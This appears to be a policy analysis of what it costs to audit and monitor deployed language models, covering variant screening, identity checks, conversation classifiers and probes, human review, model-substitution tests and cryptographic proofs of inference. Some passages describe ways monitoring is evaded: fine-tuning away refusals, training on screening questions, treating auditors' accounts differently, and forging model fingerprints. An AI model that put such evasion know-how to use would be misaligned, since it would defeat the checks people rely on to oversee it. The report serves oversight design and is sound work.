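Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models. Two variants of one base model often behave alike, so testing both in full may be redundant. Casper and colleagues don't say how a rule for model families should work, and they acknowledge that closely related models sometimes behave differently.

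The EU already treats a developer's own fine-tuning as part of the original model's lifecycle. The same approach could cover customers' fine-tuned variants if the developer hosts them all. An auditor would examine the base model thoroughly, then test the developer's procedure for catching unsafe variants, for example by submitting 100 variants known to be unsafe and counting how many it catches. The cost of this test doesn't depend on how many customers fine-tune the model.

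Models in the same family should share only some findings, though. A hiring tool and a medical scribe built on the same base model could reasonably share findings about cyberattacks, but each would need separate evidence about its own field.

### Screening 10,000 variants

A graduated procedure could have three stages:

1. Software gives every variant and its base model the same few hundred requests and compares the answers.
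2. If the variant does noticeably worse, a specialist runs tests chosen for its intended use and reads some of the answers.
3. If the variant has gained a dangerous ability, or its owner wants to use it for something riskier, an auditor examines it in full.

A variant for a high-risk use, such as giving medical advice, should go straight to the second stage, because a general screen won't reveal whether its advice is bad.

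Suppose a developer has 10,000 variants, and for each one the screen costs $10, the targeted tests cost $2,000 and a full audit costs $300,000. Auditing every variant would cost $3 billion. Screening them all would cost $100,000, and testing the 1% that the screen flags would cost another $200,000. The total would be $30 per variant, or $300,000, which is the price of a single level 1 audit.

| Share flagged | Screens and targeted tests | Total if one flagged variant in ten needs a full audit |
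|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | $300,000 | $3.3 million |
| 5% | $1.1 million | $16.1 million |
| 20% | $4.1 million | $64.1 million |
| 100% | $20.1 million | $320.1 million |

Even if the screen flagged everything, the first two stages would cost less than 1% of $3 billion. Full audits soon take up most of the budget, so the rule for deciding when to order one matters more than the price of the screen.

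A $10 screen is realistic for text questions, which cost a fraction of a cent each with a cheap model. An agent test costs just under $2 a run, so $10 would buy only about five runs. Variants that operate tools would therefore need a more expensive screen.

A flag rate of 1% is also optimistic. Fraser and colleagues found some loss of safety in every case, so a screen that flagged any deterioration might flag nearly all the variants, and someone has to decide how much deterioration is acceptable. If 10% of variants are unsafe and the screen flags only 1% of all variants, it misses at least 900 of every 1,000 unsafe ones.

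Suppose instead that 100 variants are unsafe, and the screen catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 20 safe ones. The budget stays at $300,000, but 20 unsafe variants pass. If each serves 40 organisations, as Ambience's technology does, 800 organisations will be using an unsafe model that has passed a check. If a stricter screen doubled the cost per variant to $20 and caught ten more unsafe variants, the extra screening would cost $100,000, or $10,000 for each one.

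A developer could also run the targeted tests on a random sample of the variants that passed. Testing 299 of them, the sample size for detecting a 1% violation rate, would cost about $600,000 and triple the budget. With only 20 unsafe variants among 9,900, the chance of finding at least one is about 46%.

Checking the training data before fine-tuning may help, but it can't replace testing the finished model. Harmless examples pass through filters that look for toxic content. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicts how training will change a model. The prediction took about seven and a half minutes on one processor for a model that took 42 minutes to train. In one test, the method predicted that a behaviour would appear in 23.2% of answers, while filters based on keywords and meaning predicted no change. After training, the behaviour appeared in 63.4% of answers. A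 developer could use such a method to warn customers before they pay for training, but a low prediction isn't a good enough reason to approve a variant.

*SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring and repairing safety losses, says that whoever fine-tuned the model is best placed to use the library. This makes sense for repairs, since that company has the training data and knows what the model is for. But the company also has a reason to want the model to pass, and could train it on the screening questions if it knew them, so the developer or an auditor should keep some of the questions secret. Every repaired variant should also be screened again, since one of Paramkusham's remedies made matters worse. According to *SafeTune*, it is still unknown whether repairs last through further fine-tuning.

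### How long a result stays valid

Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want a finding to lapse automatically when one of its stated conditions no longer holds.

Different changes call for different amounts of retesting. If a software firm moves its product to a new base model, it has to fine-tune again, which produces a new variant that needs the whole procedure. If a customer rewrites the instructions, rerunning the screen with the new ones may be enough. A new tool should get targeted tests, at least if it lets the model spend money or change medical records. When only the use changes, the old measurements remain accurate, but they may not cover what matters for the new use.

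The cost depends on how often these changes happen. If the developer releases three base models a year and customers rebuild all 10,000 variants each time, the $300,000 procedure costs $900,000 a year. Rerunning the $10 screen on every variant each month would cost $1.2 million a year, excluding the cost of investigating flags.

Some AI agents keep learning while people use them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that an agent that updates its weights from new data changes in ways the original assessment didn't evaluate. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish this from a chatbot that remembers a user's preferences, where only the model's input changes. An agent that updates its weights every night in effect produces 365 variants a year. Screening them all at $10 each would cost $3,650 a year, or $36.5 million for 10,000 such agents. Their owners could reduce this cost by updating less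 often or by screening only after a large change.

### After the weights are downloaded

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy on their own computer, and the developer can't count, screen or withdraw these copies. Williams and colleagues discuss rules that would make developers limit fine-tuning or cut off customers who misuse it, but these rules depend on the developer still controlling access. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that runs on a laptop and learns its owner's habits, and nobody else would know that it had changed.

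Some variants can be checked because their makers publish them. A website that hosted all 2,700 variants of the four small models could screen them for $27,000. The screen would find some unsafe variants, since some makers deliberately removed the refusals. An inspector can also test the copy that a hospital runs, if the hospital cooperates. But an inspector can't test a criminal's private copy, or sample such copies without a list of them.

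Auditors can do the most useful work before a model's weights are published. Fraser and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cheap fine-tuning on harmful examples cut a group of models' refusals of unsafe requests from 100% to about 1%. An auditor can strip a model's safeguards the same way and measure what it can do without them. This test costs the same whether ten people or ten million later download the model. If the stripped model gives serious help with cyberattacks, the developer should assume, when deciding whether to publish the weights, that somebody will build the same variant.

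## What does it cost to check how a model is used after release?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers, by contrast, can see who uses the model and what they ask for. It can check customers' identities and scan conversations for signs of misuse. Customers check the model's answers before relying on them. The total cost of all these checks grows with use, but the cost of each one varies. A software scan costs almost nothing, while checking a medical note takes minutes of a physician's time.

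### Checking who the customer is

OpenAI and Anthropic collect much the same information. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration or tax number, and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with public records. An individual photographs an original government-issued ID and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure run by a contractor, Persona, which holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example during an appeal.

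Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes verifying every customer. OpenAI may ask for verification before it gives access to certain products, features or models, and a customer who fails can keep using whatever was already available. Anthropic says it is introducing verification for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities.

Some of the strictest checks apply to models that can help break into computer systems. OpenAI's Daybreak programme relaxes the usual refusals for security professionals. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that the programme began in May 2026 and gained two tiers in August. Blue is for defensive work, and Red also covers tasks such as attacking a system with its owner's permission. To get Blue, individuals need a paid account, a verified identity and a physical security key, which helps protect the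 account from theft. Red is only for organisations, which need separate approval and stronger verification. OpenAI also considers what applicants want to do and whether they could strengthen security more widely, which takes more judgement than verifying identity.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train powerful AI models on rented computers. Its analysis in the Federal Register (2024) assumed that each check, including record-keeping, would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer's business, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed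 Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy.

Each provider would also have spent about $11,000 to understand the rule and design a programme, then $6,600 to $43,000 a year to update and certify it. For a provider with 100 new foreign customers a year, the checks would cost $3,900, which is less than even the cheapest upkeep. For a provider with 100,000, the checks would cost $3.9 million and the upkeep would add about 1% at most.

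The estimate for the whole industry ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, because the Department didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837 and assumed anywhere from 100 to 1,000 new accounts at each. The $39 also rests on an assumption about staff time, and Rinehart has shown how unreliable such assumptions can be. A developer probably spends less than $39 on a routine check through a phone camera and more on a review of a security firm's plans.

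A developer can save most of the money by checking only the customers who want risky access. With a million new customers a year, checking all of them at $39 each would cost $39 million. If 2% of them want risky access, checking only those would cost $780,000.

An identity check makes penalties for misuse harder to escape. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so somebody who loses a verified account can't easily verify another. But customers who pass the check can still misuse the model, and OpenAI has to notice the misuse before it can close their accounts.

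### Scanning every conversation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers scan conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and block the answer if they find any. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version adds about 1% to computation and has a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless requests.

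Most of the saving comes from using a cheap filter to decide which conversations the expensive one should read. If the cheap filter costs *a* per conversation, the expensive one costs *b*, and the cheap one passes on a share *s*, then:

cost per conversation = *a* + (*s* × *b*)

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an early design in which a cheap filter cost about a third as much as an expensive one and passed about 10% of conversations to it. If the expensive filter costs 100 units per conversation, the average total is 33 + 10 = 43 units per conversation. The cheap filter accounts for more than three-quarters of that because it runs on every conversation.

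They then replaced the low-compute filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. In their worked example, the probe needs about 1/20,000 as much computing per token as even a small separate model would.

| Design | Share the expensive filter reads | Cost per conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expensive filter alone | 100% | 100 |
| Separate cheap filter first | 10% | 43 |
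| Probe first | 5.5% | about 5.5 |

The drop from 43 to 5.5 almost exactly matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier they started with, although a newer classifier and more efficient software alone accounted for a threefold saving.

Frequent mistakes by the probe are acceptable because they only lead to a closer look. Out of every 10,000 requests, the probe sends about 550 for that closer look, and the whole system refuses five. If the system refused every request the probe flagged, users would get 110 times as many refusals.

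These figures cover only one group of dangers. A developer that also wants to catch fraud or cyberattacks has to train and test filters for those. A hospital can't use a filter for weapons advice to check whether its AI scribe recorded the right drug dose.

### Reading what the software flags

Software can block an answer by itself, but a person should probably review the conversation before the developer closes an account or calls the police. If a model handles 100 million conversations a day and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, that makes 100,000 false alarms a day. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

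That makes 100,000 cases a day. At three minutes each, reading them takes 5,000 hours, which is an eight-hour day for 625 people. Conversations also arrive at weekends and on holidays, so the developer would have to employ about 1,000 people to keep 625 at work every day. If another filter looks at the flagged cases first and passes on only 2%, 13 people can read the remaining 2,000 in a day.

| Conversations a day | Wrongly flagged | Reviewers, all flagged cases | Reviewers, after another filter |
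|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 625 | 13 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 6,250 | 125 |

The Commerce Department valued a manager's time at $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads. Reviewers would probably earn less than managers, but at that rate, reviewing every flagged case from 100 million daily conversations would cost about $215 million a year, and reviewing 2% of those cases would cost about $4.3 million.

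Filtering also changes how often a reviewer sees a genuine case. Suppose 100 of the 100 million conversations are dangerous and the initial scan catches 90 of them. About one flagged case in 1,100 is then genuine. A reviewer who reads 160 cases a day would see one genuine case a week, and might well dismiss it out of habit. If the extra filter keeps 72 of the 90, one case in 29 is genuine and each of the 13 reviewers sees five or six a day. But the extra filter also discards 18 dangerous conversations that the scan caught.

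A developer can reduce such losses by combining filters that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less about attempted misuse than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and a classifier worked better than using either alone.

The number of reviewers still grows in proportion to traffic unless the rate of false alarms falls. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% would offset a nearly eightfold increase in traffic. If traffic grows faster than the filters improve, the developer has to hire more reviewers, review a smaller share of cases, or spend less time on each.

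### Customers who check the answers

Customers usually have to decide for themselves whether an answer is right, and the time this takes doesn't appear in any auditor's fee. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much of an AI tool's output a person has to review. The study used six kinds of paperwork from financial firms, including extracting figures from fund documents, reconciling balances and summarising filings. It tested four models, each set up in three ways:

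- a plain tool that simply did the task;
- a tool that also cited its sources, stated its confidence in each item, and declined to answer when the document didn't support an answer;
- a tool that did all this and then reread and corrected its own work.

The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1% of items after a person reviewed those with the lowest confidence. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would set its rules in a pilot and then apply them to new work.

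The plain tool was right 96% of the time, but a reviewer had to read everything because the tool didn't indicate which 4% was wrong. The tool with citations and stated confidence was right 95% of the time, and the reviewer had to read only 49%. Since this tool was slightly less accurate, the reduction in reading came entirely from the reviewer knowing where to look.

The cut-off behind the 49% figure kept errors within the 1% limit in only 17 of 20 cases. In the other three, a firm that trusted it would have let through more errors than it intended. The tool that reread its own work reduced the review to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool and stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 cases. This was a small study by one researcher, and most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so firms may have to review more in practice.

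The saving also depends on the task. When the tools summarised real filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A medical note is also a summary, so a scribe's confidence might not help a physician decide which notes to leave unchecked, and Cleveland Clinic's physicians have to approve every note anyway.

If it takes two minutes to check a note properly, the clinic's million visits would require about 33,000 hours of checking. At $100 an hour for a physician's time, that is $3.3 million, or 11 times the price of the cheapest level 1 audit. The clinic may still save money, because writing a note from scratch can take much longer than checking one. Ahuja likewise says that a paperwork tool can pay for itself even if somebody checks everything, provided that checking is much cheaper than doing the work.

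### Is human attention the bottleneck?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this kind of checking to limit how much value people get from AI. In their economic model, computing keeps making work cheaper to produce, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. They point out that early AI products did well in areas such as chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds.

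Suppose an AI draft costs $1 and a person's check costs $5, so checking is 83% of the total cost. If the draft becomes 13 times cheaper in a year, as Roodman and Bye found for benchmark scores, it costs 8 cents and checking is 98% of the total. Any further fall in the price of AI can then save the firm at most 8 cents per draft. The firm can save much more only by checking less, and some of the resulting harm may fall on other people.

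Catalini and colleagues also worry that too few people will be able to do the checking, because junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work that AI is taking over. They argue that using AI to check AI may not solve the problem, because both systems may miss the same mistakes and people may trust the result too much.

The argument is theoretical, and the evidence so far is mixed. Ahuja's tools that reread their own work were less accurate than the plain tools in 11 comparisons and more accurate in four. This weakly supports the worry about shared blind spots, though the difference could easily be chance. But Anthropic's filters show that the cost of some checks can fall very quickly. People had to decide in advance what counted as dangerous and test whether the software detected it, and the software could then apply their judgement to every conversation.

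Human attention seems most likely to be a bottleneck where every answer needs fresh judgement. For example, a physician who checks a note has to remember what that patient said, which doesn't help them check the next patient's note.

### What the developer can't see

Monitoring requires access to conversations that customers may have good reasons to keep private. Hospitals and law firms, for example, may want a "zero data retention" contract, under which the developer doesn't store their conversations. This protects patients and clients if somebody breaks into the developer's servers.

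Software can still scan these conversations as they happen. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system scores an answer while the model is writing it, and needs to carry only one number, its running average, from each token to the next, so it could stop a dangerous answer without keeping a transcript. But without transcripts, the 13 reviewers would have nothing to read, and the developer couldn't search past conversations after learning about a new kind of misuse.

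One compromise would be to store only flagged conversations, and only for a limited time. If the software flags 0.1% of conversations, no transcript is kept of the other 99.9%. Customers would have to accept that a reviewer would read a few harmless conversations. OpenAI handles data storage separately for its most sensitive access, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention. If projects that already have zero data retention run into trouble using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, OpenAI tells them to make sure that "Private Safety Processing" is set up.

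Resellers and software vendors also limit what a developer can see. When a request arrives from Ambience's account, OpenAI may not know which of the 40 organisations it came from. If one hospital misuses the product, OpenAI might have to choose between cutting off all 40 and relying on Ambience to identify the hospital.

For Daybreak, OpenAI avoids this problem by forbidding approved customers to resell their access or build it into products for others. Approved partners can do security work for clients, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says access to the models stays with the partner. Such a ban would be impractical for ordinary access, because companies such as Ambience exist to build products on other firms' models.

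The proposed cloud rule would have required foreign resellers to run their own identity checks and the American provider to make sure they did. The Commerce Department estimated that explaining the requirements to resellers would cost each provider $15,730, but it couldn't estimate how many resellers there were because cloud companies keep this information private. An auditor who wants to sample a reseller's customers faces a similar lack of information and would need the reseller's cooperation.

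### Testing the monitoring from outside

An auditor can learn a lot about a developer's monitoring without reading any customer's conversations. The simplest method is to open ordinary accounts, send requests that the monitoring software should catch, and count how many it misses. If the auditor sends 299 varied requests and the software catches them all, the detection formula gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of requests of that kind.

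As when testing a model, the auditor also needs skilled people to try to get past the software. The testers of Anthropic's final system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. At $100 an hour, that work would cost about $174,000 whether the developer handled a million conversations a day or a billion. The results also depend on who does the testing. In the bounty programme for an earlier version, nobody found a single method that worked for all the test questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

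The auditor can measure false alarms by running the software on harmless public conversations. Two of the earlier systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested were set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. The public data overstated refusals by less than a factor of three. The developer's own totals would give a better figure, and the developer could share them without revealing anything about individual customers.

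These totals can also show that a review team is too small to review its cases properly. Suppose a developer reports that 13 reviewers handle 20,000 cases a day. In an eight-hour day, each case would get about 19 seconds, which is hardly enough to read a conversation, let alone judge it. The auditor can also use its own test requests to see how long it takes someone to act on them and whether the account is closed. With the developer's consent, the auditor could also test the identity checks by applying with false company documents.

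The developer might recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them more strictly, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. It might also have switched the filters off for a large customer that complained about refusals. The auditor should therefore send some requests through resellers and, with the customers' permission, through accounts with zero data retention. Even then, the tests show only that the software was running for the requests the auditor sent. For the rest of the 100 million conversations, the auditor has to trust the developer's records or ask for cryptographic evidence that the software processed those conversations.

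## Can technical proof replace inspection of each deployment?

Cryptographic evidence could also show whether customers get the model that the auditor tested. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, storing the weights at lower precision or dropping the start of a long conversation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that customers can't detect such changes from the output text alone if the provider makes them rarely. If a machine could check for these changes, the findings of one shared audit would apply to thousands of customers without anyone visiting each one.

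### Asking for random numbers

The cheapest check uses only the model's answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of "shadow" APIs (unofficial resellers of other firms' models) in which about 46% of services failed an identity test. One service that advertised GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

Their own test, IRIS, relies on the fact that language models are bad at being random. One model may choose the digit 7 far more often than another. The test has four steps:

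1. The auditor asks a trusted copy of the promised model, and several likely substitutes, for short random strings.
2. Software learns to tell the models apart by their habits.
3. The auditor uses these results to fix the number of queries and the threshold for an alarm.
4. The auditor sends the queries to the suspect service and compares its answers with those of the promised model.

If the provider has replaced the model for every request, about eight queries are enough to distinguish almost perfectly between 17 commercial models. It is harder to detect a provider that replaces only some answers. Suppose a share *ε* of requests goes to a substitute, and a share *s* of the substitute's answers look clearly foreign. If the real model almost never gives such answers, the number of queries needed to keep the chance of missing the substitution below *δ* is:

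*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*ε* × *s*)

If a service diverts 10% of requests and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, the auditor needs 30 queries when every substitute answer is recognizably from another model, and 300 when only one in ten is. Zhang and colleagues measured similar growth, typically needing about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to distinguish honest services from ones that diverted 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of requests. When two models give similar answers, the number of queries grows with 1/*ε*² instead, where *ε* is the diverted share, so halving that share quadruples the queries.

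Those measurements show how well the test ranks dishonest services above honest ones. An auditor who wants to accuse a provider also needs a low rate of false alarms, which takes more evidence. With 80 queries and a stricter threshold, IRIS detected 30% diversion 85% of the time but 10% diversion only 30% of the time. It wrongly flagged honest services 1.7% of the time on average, but more than half the time for one pair of models. These results exclude 54 of the 272 pairs because the models were too hard to tell apart, either because they were closely related or because the promised model's answers weren't distinctive enough for a substitute's to stand out.

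The auditor needs at least 1,000 reference answers for 16 queries, or 10,000 for 166 queries, to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5% with the faster version of the test. Collecting these answers is a fixed cost, because the auditor can reuse them for every service that offers the same model.

An auditor who has the model's weights can use ordinary conversations to test whether another model has been substituted for the promised one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. A test of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In another setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected 10% substitution and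 caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

At these prices, 1,000 customers could each test their own service for about $160 in total, plus the GPU time. But the tests can flag a provider that is serving the right model. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open model, because they used different numerical precision or software. A dishonest provider might also evade the tests, since researchers have fine-tuned a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. The tests might miss the substitution that matters most for safety, a variant with its refusals trained away, because it would be very closely related to the original.

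### Chips that sign their answers

Hardware attestation provides evidence from the computer instead of the text. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, records fingerprints of the software it loads and creates a secret signing key that never leaves the chip. The chip then issues a report, backed by its manufacturer, that ties the key to the hardware and the recorded software. A customer can compare the fingerprints with those of the software the auditor examined, then check the signature on each answer.

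Companies already use this method. 0G (2026), which runs a computing network for AI, says it signs every response this way, using Intel processors and Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a related design at Google, whose Private AI Compute service gives a machine its credentials only if its attestation matches the expected values. Anthropic has published a similar scheme with Pattern Labs but calls it a sketch.

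Attestation slows computation little because the chip still runs the model as usual. In simulations of one system that combines H100 attestation with occasional cryptographic checks, throughput was 99% of normal. Slowdowns in real data centres may be larger. The overhead grows with the amount of computing rather than the number of customers, since one attested machine can serve many of them.

The main weakness is that customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song notes that this includes its master keys, its built-in software and its protection against attacks that extract secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. According to noze, Nvidia says its H100 protections don't cover "sophisticated physical attacks". This is a serious gap when the company under audit owns the building and can open the machines.

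The signature also covers only what the chip records. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, has announced an open format called TRACE for attested records of which software ran, which policies applied and which tools an AI agent used. With these records, an auditor could check whether a customer's safety filters were on. By contrast, noze points out that an ordinary log shows that someone called the model but not which weights produced the answer.

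### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the method, which works roughly as follows for a language model:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint that prevents the developer from changing them later without detection.
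2. It rewrites the model's arithmetic as a very large set of equations.
3. For each answer, it produces a proof that all the equations hold for the committed weights.
4. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

The proof can be much shorter than the calculation because a verifier can use random challenges to catch errors. Much of a model's work is adding up products, and a technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds of challenges. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A developer that claimed a false total would almost certainly fail the check, because it would have to guess the challenges in advance to pass.

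The developer bears most of the cost. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that generating a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the original calculation. Two prototypes from November 2026 need much less work. Anthropic and its collaborators built one, FlashProve, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg (2026) presents the other in *Sable*.

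| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time, relative to ordinary computing | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Part of the reply covered | One token by default | Every token |

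The multiples aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline was a fast commercial-style system and Sable's was its own software. Sable's proofs gradually reveal the model's weights, so it suits auditors of open models.

Some of the computation doesn't have to be repeated for each request. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, and the commitment then covers about 16 million requests. A service that proved 100 million conversations a day would use that up in less than four hours. The rest of the computation depends on the length of the text and the size of the model. In Xia and colleagues' tests of proofs for fine-tuning, the work on the fixed weights stayed at about 11.5 seconds as inputs grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the comparable work on intermediate results rose from 6 seconds to 55. Larger models take longer to prove, but the time grows more slowly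 than the number of parameters. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a model with 104 times as many parameters took 8.3 times as long.

Both prototypes prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently on different machines. In one test, Sable's version and the original model agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's top choice at every position. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version for a strict proof to work. An auditor should treat that version as a variant and screen it like any other.

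Song proposes leaving the ordinary service unchanged and having the developer prove only random pieces of each calculation. The developer commits to a record of its work before it learns which pieces it must prove. If half the pieces were bad, five random checks would have a 97% chance of finding a bad one. Song's public version uses 315 checks because a dishonest developer could privately retry until it got a lucky selection. But at the default settings, a developer could still skip almost half the computation and pass. Reducing the share it could skip to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to produce a less demanding proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

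None of these proof systems is part of an ordinary commercial service. Ticong reports that the published FlashProve code is an unmaintained research project and that Anthropic has announced no plan to add it to Claude. The start-up Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, but noze found in August 2026 that outsiders could not rerun the benchmark.

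### Running a sample again

An auditor who can use the model's weights has a simpler option. The developer publishes a fingerprint of every logged conversation, the auditor picks some at random, and the developer hands over the full records. The auditor then runs the same model on the same inputs and compares the answers. The developer has to publish the fingerprints before the auditor picks the sample, because a developer that knew the sample in advance could use the right model for those conversations alone.

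To reproduce an answer, the auditor needs the model's weights, the full context (including hidden instructions) and the random seed that determined the model's choices, according to Song. Tiny rounding differences can also change an answer, and they depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests the machine processed together. Once researchers knew these details, they could predict outputs down to the last bit for several types of Nvidia chip. Most of the details stay constant, so the developer would mainly need to record the number of requests in each batch.

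If an exact match isn't practical, the developer can store a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which the auditor checks for an approximate match. One such method needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer.

Anchuri and colleagues check even less of the calculation. The developer commits to a record of the value of every neuron (a single unit in the network). The checker picks one neuron at the output and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the process back to the input. This takes the developer milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments, the check reliably exposed substitute models that behaved very differently, and a few natural attempts to forge the record failed. These results are weaker evidence than a mathematical proof that no forgery could succeed. The check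 also reveals some of the model's internal values.

Recomputation has two practical problems. The developer of a closed model won't give outsiders its weights, so the auditor would have to work on the developer's premises or on a machine that both sides trust. The developer could also leave conversations out of the log. Customers could help detect this by checking that the log contains fingerprints of their own conversations. A hospital with a zero data retention contract could keep the transcripts itself and choose which ones the auditor reruns.

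### The price of 100 million answers

Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times the cost of computing the answer, which therefore costs about 0.14 cents. The table applies these figures to a service with 100 million requests a day, and to a random sample of 299 answers, the number needed to detect substitution in 1% of answers.

| Method | Cost of every answer, per day | Cost of 299 answers | Status |
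|---|---:|---:|---|
| Attestation, with a 1% slowdown | $1,400 | – | In use |
| Running the model again | $140,000 | $0.42 | Demonstrated in research |
| Full cryptographic proof | $6.4 million | $19 | Prototype |

Proving every answer would cost $2.3 billion a year, so it makes sense only where a wrong answer would be very expensive. Checking only a sample costs so little that the choice of method hardly affects the computing bill. Most of the money would go to building the system, protecting the logs and paying auditors, and those costs are largely fixed.

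A sample across the whole service would probably miss a provider that cheated only one customer out of 100,000. Each customer could ask for its own sample of 299. For 100,000 customers, this would cost $1.9 million with full proofs or about $42,000 with reruns. The cost grows in proportion to the number of customers, but a developer could easily absorb the 42 cents per customer for reruns.

### Counting data centres instead of customers

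Governments might also want to know whether a developer has secretly trained or deployed a model, which checking declared answers can't reveal. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how countries could check one another's compliance with AI rules. They consider only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and describe six "layers" of evidence.

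| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip securely logs what it runs | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and look for undeclared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place | Needs new analysis methods and trusted computers |
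| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments collect their own evidence | Other countries can't easily verify it |

Verification has two parts. Inspectors check that the declared work matches the operator's description, for example by rerunning pieces of it. They also check that the declared work accounts for all the computing, which includes looking for hidden data centres. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If sensors show that the chips were busy throughout but the operator can account for only 7 million chip-hours, inspectors should ask how the other 200,000 were used. That is enough to keep about 278 chips running all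 month.

The number of data centres depends on total computing, whereas the number of deployments depends on how many people find a use for the model. If a developer serves 100,000 customers from ten data centres, inspectors have ten places to visit. Another 50,000 customers who draft a few emails a day might not require an eleventh data centre. The verification layers are also meant to work independently, so that whistleblowers might expose a violation that the sensors missed.

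Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale activities. Running 2,000 chips for two months uses about 2.9 million chip-hours, while the 42-minute fine-tuning run in an earlier example used less than one. Making 10,000 such variants would take about 7,000 chip-hours, or a quarter of a percent of what the 2,000 chips use. Data-centre inspectors would also see little difference between a model that drafts medical notes and one that rejects job applicants.

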